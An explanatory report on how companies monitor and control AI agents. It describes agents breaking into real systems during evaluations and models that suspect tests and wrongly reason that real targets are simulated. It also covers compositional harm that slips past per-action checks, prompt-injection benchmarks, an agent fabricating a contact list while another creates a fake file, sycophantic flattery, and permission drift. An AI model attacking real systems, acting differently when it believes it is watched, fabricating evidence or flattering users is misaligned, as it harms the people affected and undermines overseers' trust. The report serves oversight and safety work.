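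Laboratories may have paid less attention to training and evaluations because these normally run in sandboxes. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in internal evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that sandboxes alone are not enough for highly capable models. The company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI also committed to real-time monitoring of its evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of them. An ordinary company could easily make the same mistake with pilot projects and test environments, particularly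 those with internet access or a copy of a real credential.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had weaknesses. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported several in the company's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic had already fixed some of them, and none seriously undermined the main claims in its risk report.

Anthropic also had trouble identifying which records to search. In July 2026, it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it believed could have had internet access and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR and discovered a fourth incident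 in them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This makes it less likely that many serious incidents remain hidden, but four known cases are a small test of the scan. A scan that missed 20% of such incidents would still have a 41% chance of finding all four (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it ran the wider search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

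### When a model suspects a test

Developers test a monitor by staging situations in which an agent might misbehave and counting how often the monitor detects misbehaviour. The result is hard to interpret if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test.

Models increasingly recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's measure is stricter, because it counts only transcripts in which the model's internal activity links awareness of a test to a choice the model makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share by that measure at 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. OpenAI also reports more signs of test awareness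 in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

If the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs, only about 40 of 1,000 test runs would be free of that suspicion. If it had a 1% chance of misbehaving in each of those 40 runs, there would be about a two-thirds chance of seeing no misbehaviour in any of them (0.99⁴⁰). The other 960 runs are still informative if the suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour. But cheema points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that test awareness has on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

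OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone will judge them) heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look less safe than they were, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. They are less reliable for estimating how often a particular model will misbehave in real use.

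The same doubt applies to the monitor's miss rate. A monitor that catches 90% of staged misbehaviour may catch more or less of the misbehaviour in real work if the two look different. Records of real work avoid this problem, but they contain few harmful actions, and nobody has a list of the ones the monitor missed. A company therefore needs both kinds of evidence and should be wary when a monitor's only good results come from staged tests.

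Test awareness is one of several changes that make monitoring harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitors often read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. Complete records of actions are still useful in those cases, which is another reason to keep them.

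A model's belief that it is in a test can also mislead the person who reads the flag. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Company staff reviewing a flag should likewise check which system the action reached before accepting the agent's view that nothing real was at stake.

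## How do steps that each look harmless add up to harm?

Permissions, approval prompts and many automated checks judge an agent's actions one at a time, but some harm comes from combining actions that are each acceptable. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a confidential file about a planned takeover, because it prepares briefings for the board, and to email people outside the company, because it arranges meetings with suppliers. The company forbids the agent to send outside email after reading the file.

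| What the agent does | Company's rule |
|---|---|
| Reads the file | Fine |
| Emails a supplier | Fine |
| Emails a supplier, then reads the file | Fine |
| Reads the file, then emails a supplier | Forbidden |

The last two rows contain the same two actions, so a control that checks each action separately gives the same results for both rows. It can stop the forbidden sequence only by always blocking one of the actions, which would prevent either the briefings or the meetings. Checking the email's content would help if the email quoted the file, but a paraphrase might look like ordinary business.

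To enforce the rule, the control has to store one marker, which it sets when the agent opens the file. It blocks outside email while the marker is set.

### Rules about the path

Kaptein and colleagues give a formal account of such rules. They call the sequence of steps an agent has taken its path, and record each step's type, input and output. A policy is then a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

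where A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s* is the proposed next action and Σ is the state of the organisation. Σ holds facts that one agent's path may not contain, such as which other agents have handled confidential data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy, and the company calculates it before the action runs. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later.

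In the takeover example, the policy returns 1 if s* is an outside email and P includes reading the file, and 0 otherwise. Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graded version that gives each data source a sensitivity level. The score for sending anything outside is the highest level the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum level. On a scale from 0 to 4, an agent that has read nothing more sensitive than a level 3 file would score 0.75.

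A policy engine combines the scores from all n policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Depending on the combined score v, the engine lets the action run, pauses the agent (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks the action and ends the task. Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 0.49, so several mild concerns together can block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats violations of different policies as independent, so if two policies react to the same fact, it is counted twice.

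Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a working engine's scores currently indicate severity rather than probability, because nobody has enough labelled runs to calibrate them. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four such emails would be leaks. Their paper reports no experiments, and two of the three authors work for Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. But the argument that a per-action control can't enforce a rule about order doesn't depend on the engine.

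Other controls can each do part of the job.

| Control | What it can take into account | Effect in the takeover example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Any rule that someone can put into words | Make the forbidden email less likely but can't block it |
| Access rules | Usually the agent's identity and the type of action | Block all outside email or none |
| Content filter | The content of one step | Catches a quotation from the file but may miss a paraphrase |
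| Approval of each action | Whatever the reviewer can see | Works only if the reviewer learns that the agent has read the file |
| Path-level rule | The agent, its earlier steps, the proposed action and the state of the organisation | Blocks outside email once the agent has read the file |

Hossain and colleagues showed in an experiment that reviewers can miss the harm even when they see the earlier steps. A rule that checks the sequence of steps can make approval more useful by requiring it only when an agent tries to send an outside email after opening a confidential file. This would spare reviewers most of the harmless requests.

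Companies can build some rules about sequences of actions with the policy software they already have, but it takes extra work. Widely used policy engines only permit or deny an action, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026). To make a decision depend on an earlier event, someone has to write a separate check for that event and link the two by hand. The engines also have no built-in way to attach a duty to a permission, such as "you may install this software, but you must then notify the head of security". Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that attaches such duties and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. It reached each decision in under 10 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

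### The cost in records and false alarms

Kaptein and colleagues would keep a short summary of each task so that path-level rules can be checked without rereading the whole path before every action. The summary could include the highest sensitivity level so far, whether anyone has given approval and how many steps the agent has taken. The full audit log is harder to manage because it contains the confidential data that the rules are meant to protect. They suggest keeping the decisions available for audit and restricting access to the contents of each step.

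The company also has to decide when to clear the marker. If it clears the marker at the end of each task, an agent that keeps notes between tasks could carry the file's contents into the next task. If it never clears the marker, the agent can't arrange meetings again. The company could avoid both problems by giving the briefings and the meetings to separate agents that share no notes.

Even a correctly enforced rule can block harmless work. The takeover rule would stop the agent from emailing a supplier to confirm a lunch booking, although the email has nothing to do with the file.

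*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that agents read. The rules required approval or confirmation before risky actions, such as deleting records, paying money or sending data out. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks also involve payments.

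The false alarms came mainly from gaps in the records. The AgentDojo runs include no approvals, so no payment could meet the approval condition. The rules therefore flagged actions by type, as a per-action control would have done. A company would have the same problem if it didn't record approvals or if its agents could alter the record. The system in *LEANGUARD* (2026) allows an action only if it can evaluate every relevant condition without error, so missing evidence can't count as permission. This is safer, but it will also block more harmless work when records are poor.

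Rules that fit the task work better than a simple list of allowed tools. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed largely at Google, in which a language model writes a new rule for each request. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools would have to permit payments of any amount to anyone. Sapien's rule can require the agent to look up the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender in those transactions and only for the amount received. The model writes the rule before the agent reads any outside material, so instructions planted in that material can't affect the rule.

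Under these rules, agents' success rates stayed within a few percentage points of those of unrestricted agents. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo, even if the attacker fully controlled the agent. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they excluded 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of allowed tools did. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 70.1%, because Kekatos and colleagues counted flags on recorded runs rather than running agents. Sapien also needs specific requests, because vague ones produce loose rules.

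Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running any kind of rule in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. That way, a company would discover a false alarm rate like the banking one before the rule disrupted anyone's work.

### How often harm builds up over several steps

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on an earlier benchmark, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). *SABER* measured how often coding agents cause harm through steps that each look plausible. Hu, Tang and colleagues ran 13 models on 716 tasks, for 9,308 runs in total. Each run started in a fresh sandbox containing a realistic software project.

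There were three kinds of task. In 289 tasks, the project's files or tool outputs contained malicious instructions. In 186, there was no attacker, but the agent could fulfill a legitimate request either safely or by a risky shortcut. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a note in a README file, showed that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

Fixed rules checked each run for harmful commands and changes, and a language model looked for harm the rules had missed. The model also judged whether the harm was compositional, meaning it arose from a sequence of actions that each looked harmless. A second, automatic check could identify compositional harm from patterns such as reading data and then sending it out.

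| Model | Compositional harm | Any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 19.3% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5 | 21.1% | 71.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.0% | 77.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.8% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.1% | 78.6% |
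| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 84.7% |

The average rate of compositional harm across the models was 21.0%. This rate excludes runs in which a model caused no harm but failed at the task or refused it unnecessarily, so that a model doesn't look safe just because it got nothing done. The exclusion leaves 8,146 of the 9,308 runs. When these are pooled, about 1,735 involved compositional harm, which is 21.3% of the remaining runs and 18.6% of all runs.

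Most of the harm didn't depend on a sequence of harmless-looking steps. If all 1,735 runs with compositional harm are also among the 6,015 harmful ones, they make up about 29% of harmful runs overall, about 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 44% for DeepSeek-R1. Controls on single actions are therefore still worth having, though they can't cover everything.

Compositional harm occurred in 32.9% of runs on tasks about unauthorised access and 28.1% of those about leaking information, but in only 8.1% of those about destroying files. The difference makes sense, because a leak normally requires the agent to obtain information and then pass it on, while a single command can delete a folder. A company that can't write path-level rules for everything could start with confidential data and credentials.

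SABER's rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every task contained a trap. Companies now have newer models than the 13 tested, and the sandbox only simulated the internet. The compositional label is less certain than the harm label. Human auditors agreed with 350 of 360 outcome labels in a sample, but those labels don't distinguish compositional harm from other harm. SABER also didn't test approval controls, so the 21.0% isn't the share of harm that a per-action reviewer would miss. A reviewer might have refused one of the steps for another reason.

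### When no single log holds the sequence

Even a path-level rule can fail when several agents are involved, because no single agent takes the whole path. Suppose one agent reads the takeover file and saves a summary in a shared folder, and a second agent emails that summary to a supplier. Neither agent's log contains the forbidden sequence, because one agent opened the file and the other sent the email. Reid and colleagues list this scattering of information across agents as a risk factor because it makes failures harder to trace and harder for a human overseer to understand.

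To catch the leak, the company needs a shared record, and the summary has to inherit the file's confidential label. Kaptein and colleagues propose something similar for when one agent hands work to another. At a minimum, the first agent's record should take on the highest sensitivity level that the second one reached. But every document that draws on the summary also inherits its label, so the rule blocks more harmless email. The shared record can also lag behind when many agents work at once, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that their engine may then miss violations.

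Copies of one agent can cause harm together without communicating. If 40 copies of a refund agent misread the same rule and each wrongly refunds $90, every refund stays below a $100 approval limit, but the company loses $3,600. A limit on total refunds across all copies could catch this.

Having several agents vote is a weak safeguard when they share a flaw. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models and hiding the agents' first answers from one another, because models tend to conform to an apparent majority.

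Using models from several companies didn't prevent a failure in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. According to Reid and colleagues, in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

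The first mistake was a language model making something up, which is common, and creating an empty file or searching a folder is harmless. There would have been no reason for an access rule to block any of these steps. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence, which would have distinguished the empty file Sonnet created from one it had found. They also recommend that agents hand over work in a fixed format with required fields, so that the receiving agent asks about missing information instead of guessing.

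### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can also cause harm because each agent does only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In each team, a manager split the work into eight pieces for eight coders.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

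With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, missing roughly 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Missing more patients also saved money, so the teams' code wasn't necessarily worse. But a company that had tested only the single agent would have expected the team's program to be much more cautious than it was.

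Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which suggests they account for 84% of the original difference.

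That percentage is less certain than it looks. Nobody randomly assigned the testing or fixing, so something else may have led to both more testing and better programs. A language model also identified the behaviours from transcripts after being given the outcome of each run. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced which behaviours it identified.

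The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues changed the teams directly.

| Change to the team, sepsis task | Gain over the ordinary team, all five models |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 points |
| One coder appointed as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 points |

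The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for that safety didn't reliably help either. The document didn't increase testing, so it seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making each coder more cautious.

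A second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, gave similar but weaker results. Combining the document and the lead brought most models close to the single agent's safety score, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on this task. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised Opus 4.1's score above the single agent's.

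The study covers only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. But the remedies are easy enough to try with other models. A company could make one agent or person responsible for the finished result, with the authority to change any part of it, and test the assembled product before using it. A path-level rule would have helped little in the sepsis task, because no sequence of actions was forbidden and the harm came from what the finished program did.

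The company would also need to test the team on its own kind of work, because a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender task.

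## How do small changes to an agent or its permissions weaken its controls over time?

A company tests and approves an agent, but the agent may be quite different six months later. Developers add tools and edit its instructions, users turn off permission prompts, and suppliers replace the model. Most companies review changes to important software before they go live, and they usually sort them by risk, so routine changes get little checking while major ones get tests and a meeting. This saves time, but companies rate each change separately rather than considering their combined effect.

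Suppose that in January a shop's support agent gets read access to customers' order histories, which include home addresses. The reviewer rates the change as low risk because the agent replies only to the customer who asked. In March, the agent gets a tool for posting answers on the shop's public help forum. A second reviewer rates that change as low risk too, because the forum answers come from public help pages. The agent can now post a customer's home address on the forum, and neither reviewer considered that possibility.

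The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. Twenty changes form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and testing each change alone doesn't test any of these pairs. If every pair had a 0.5% chance of causing a problem, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad pair would be 1 − 0.995¹⁹⁰, or about 61%.

The company can check all 190 pairs of changes with one test of the agent with all 20 changes in place, provided the test creates the conditions in which the problem appears. The test has to use the agent as it currently runs, not a clean copy with only the newest change added. If the test fails, someone still has to work out which changes are responsible.

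### Changes that nobody reviews

Many changes to an agent never reach a review at all.

| What changes | How it can happen without a review | Possible effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | Earlier test results may no longer apply |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | A developer or the supplier edits a line | The agent follows a restriction less reliably |
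| Tools | A connected service adds a function | The agent can do something nobody approved |
| Memory | The agent saves notes for later runs | Later runs rely on information nobody checked |
| Allow-rules | A user clicks "don't ask again" | Some commands skip the permission prompt |
| Credentials | An administrator widens a role that the agent shares | The agent's authority grows too |
| Volume of work | More teams start using the agent | Reviewers can't keep up with prompts and alerts |

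The first three can come from outside the company. Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, describes unannounced supplier updates as the failure that institutions using agents for purchasing were least prepared for. A supplier can also change the format of a service's replies or withdraw a tool, and the customer may not notice until something breaks. Saxena found that the institutions that coped best assumed any outside service could change without notice.

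A supplier can change who approves an agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The tester study suggests that this made most users safer. But a company on one of those plans whose policy required a person to approve every command could have stopped following that policy without anyone there deciding to. Anthropic didn't override default modes that users or administrators had already set, so setting the mode centrally is an easy precaution.

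### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains how three changes made the company's coding agent worse. The underlying models and the API had not changed, so an inventory entry that recorded only the model version would not have shown any of the three changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
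| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | A bug kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Performance fell 3% on one evaluation |

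The first change was a known trade-off. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic announced the new default inside the product. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss, and more testing would probably not have helped because the tests had already found it.

The second change contained a fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Recent conversations also stay in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a session has been idle for an hour, its conversation is no longer in the cache, so the system must process it again. Anthropic therefore meant to remove the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

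Instead, the software removed the earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work. It kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also stopped the cache from working, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

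This fault got past several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test, automated verification and Anthropic's own use of the product. One reason is that it appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, which a test has to create on purpose. It also arose from the interaction between conversation management, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer looking at only one of them might have missed it.

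Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One affected how the servers queued messages and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. As a result, staff missed the fault even when they tested the public version.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It then reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. That is a reason to give reviewers more of the surrounding code, although one known bug is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the newer model would find.

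The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic found the 3% drop by using a wider set of evaluations and removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. Anthropic says the word limits reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

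The first two of the three changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began after both had ended. Anthropic had trouble separating them because each affected different users at different times. Someone who never left a session idle, for example, would have escaped the caching fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that people described very different symptoms, which together looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

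Outsiders measured some of the change. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in that audit, but a company that keeps its agents' logs could check them for a similar shift without waiting for the supplier to explain it.

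Anthropic promised several new controls:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue testing the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- More staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.
- The automated code reviewer will see more of the related code.
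- Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release.

Having staff use the public version addresses combined changes most directly, because staff then work with the same mix of changes as customers. Gradual releases can add to the differences between users that made the causes hard to find, since three changes that each reach only some users can produce up to eight versions of the product (2³). A gradual release helps more if the company records which changes each session had and compares sessions with and without each change.

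### Testing the combination can also fail

A year earlier, OpenAI had tested a set of changes together and still released a bad update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model overly agreeable, or sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

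OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training separately, combines them into one model, and evaluates that model before launch. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is plausible because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But OpenAI did not report retraining the model without each change, so it hasn't shown how much the combination mattered.

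The combined model did well in the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the measured results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's launch rules had also given less weight to behavioural problems such as sycophancy. A failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but those evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the review of general behaviour was less formal. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also added sycophancy tests and concluded that no launch should count as small.

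Both companies' accounts concern the quality or behaviour of a model. Neither describes a failed permission, approval step or alarm, so they can't show how often small changes weaken safety controls. The lesson applies to some controls more than others. A change to the system prompt doesn't affect a read-only database credential. Classifiers, monitors that read the agent's reasoning, and instructions to the agent are more vulnerable, because they depend on how a model behaves or what it writes. For instance, a 25-word limit on text between tool calls gives anyone supervising the agent less explanation to read.

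A weakened safety control may also take longer to find than a drop in quality. Claude Code users noticed the decline because their work suffered, and their reports helped Anthropic identify the faults. If a change makes a classifier miss twice as many dangerous commands, users will notice fewer interruptions, if anything. Similarly, a commenter quoted by InfoQ said that in automated work, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

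### Permissions that loosen one click at a time

Users also change the controls, usually to stop an interruption. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. The share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

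Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one covering interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. If they cover only users with rules, about 24% of active users had a very broad one (48% of the 49.5% who had written rules).

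These figures don't show that users were becoming more careless. A rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it, so the share with at least one rule can rise even if people write new rules no more often than before. Some rules are sensible, such as one for a harmless test command. The growth may also have slowed since August, because auto mode removes much of the reason for writing rules.

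The larger problem is that a rule stays in force after the conditions that justified it change. Suppose a developer reasonably allows an agent to run any Python command on a laptop that can reach only test data. Four months later, a colleague who may not know about the rule adds a production credential to the laptop to investigate an outage. The agent can then run Python scripts against production without approval.

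Auto mode only suspends such broad rules, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company that turns auto mode off could bring back permissions that its developers wrote a year earlier and have forgotten.

### How people get used to deviations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls one form of this gradual loosening the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets.

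Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, they studied the damage, made a repair and saw the next shuttle return safely. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". She had expected to find managers breaking the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but found that NASA had consistently followed its decision procedure.

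Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings had so little effect. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without. Others seemed too unusual to happen again, or happened so often that they became routine. Each decision to fly also set a precedent for the next. NASA's formal review before each launch was open and adversarial, but the reviewers relied on the project teams for their information and so ratified the earlier decisions. The same pattern, with foam breaking off the fuel tank, preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

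The two dropped tables described earlier could set the same kind of precedent. If the team takes that harmless outcome as proof that agents can safely hold production credentials, it will see less reason to investigate the next deletion. A committee that reviews changes will have little reason to object if the team reports only that there have been no incidents.

Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, describes a different process, practical drift, which he defines as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His case is the accidental shooting down of two US Army helicopters by US fighter jets over northern Iraq in 1994, which killed 26 people. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, list several local changes that contributed:

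- Fighters were supposed to check the no-fly zone before other friendly aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception, and nobody had told the fighter pilots.
- Air traffic controllers normally passed aircraft to a second controller at the edge of the zone. They had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because the helicopters rarely went far inside.
- The helicopters stayed on a different radio frequency as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots' instructions didn't tell them to switch to a mode that the helicopters could receive.

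These arrangements seemed safe until the helicopters flew deep into the zone. Leveson and colleagues call part of the problem asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it don't. According to ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, which summarises Snook's theory, the danger is greatest when groups that have adapted the rules to their own tasks have to work closely together.

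A security team might let agents skip approval prompts in a test environment because it contains only invented data. If the data team later copies real customer records there to reproduce a bug, the reason for the exception no longer holds. Writing down the condition an exception depends on, and telling the people who could change that condition, might help prevent this. Asking people to take warnings more seriously would not help, because neither team ignored one.

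Both theories come from studying disasters afterwards, when the steps leading to them were easy to pick out, so they don't show how often drift ends in an accident. Many departures from procedure are harmless or even improvements, and Vaughan warns that hindsight draws attention away from the mistakes that an organisation's changes prevented.

### Pilots that nobody decided to expand

An agent's authority can grow through small changes after a successful trial. Saxena describes payment agents that began by flagging unusual transactions for people to act on. The companies relaxed the confirmation requirements because the agents were reliable, raised the limits on what the agents could do alone because it made business sense, and connected them to more services for new uses. After about eighteen months, a high-risk system was still running under the controls of a cautious pilot, and Saxena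 writes that no one had ever decided to allow this.

Saxena bases this account on conversations with banks and payment networks, but names no institution and gives no figures. Saxena's employer, the Responsible AI Institute, also promotes a risk classification tool as the remedy. Joshi and colleagues call the pattern "authority creep" and describe it as a dominant failure in practice, but they cite Saxena, so this isn't independent evidence. The mechanism is still believable, because each step needs only a small justification and a good record so far.

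Saxena recommends reclassifying an agent's risk whenever its authority, tools or access to data change materially. That rule can fail if the company compares each change only with the agent's previous settings. Suppose an agent can make payments of up to $1,000 on its own, and the company requires a new review for any increase above 30%. If the team raises the limit by 25% every quarter, no increase triggers a review, but after eighteen months the limit is $3,815. If the company instead compared each new limit with the one set at the last full review, the second increase, to $1,563, would trigger a new review.

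Joshi and colleagues propose making the limit part of the company's formal policy, so that raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record. They have not yet worked out a formal way for a team to extend a policy without overriding the rules of a higher authority. A simpler version is to store the limit in a file that only a named risk owner can change. This ensures that someone decides on each change, but they may still decide badly.

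### The cost of reviewing again

Reviewing the whole agent after every change would catch more risky combinations of changes, but few companies have the staff for it. If an agent changes 20 times a month and a full review takes two working days, the reviews occupy about two people full time. Reviewers who have passed 50 harmless changes might also start approving new ones without checking them carefully, as users might after 50 permission prompts.

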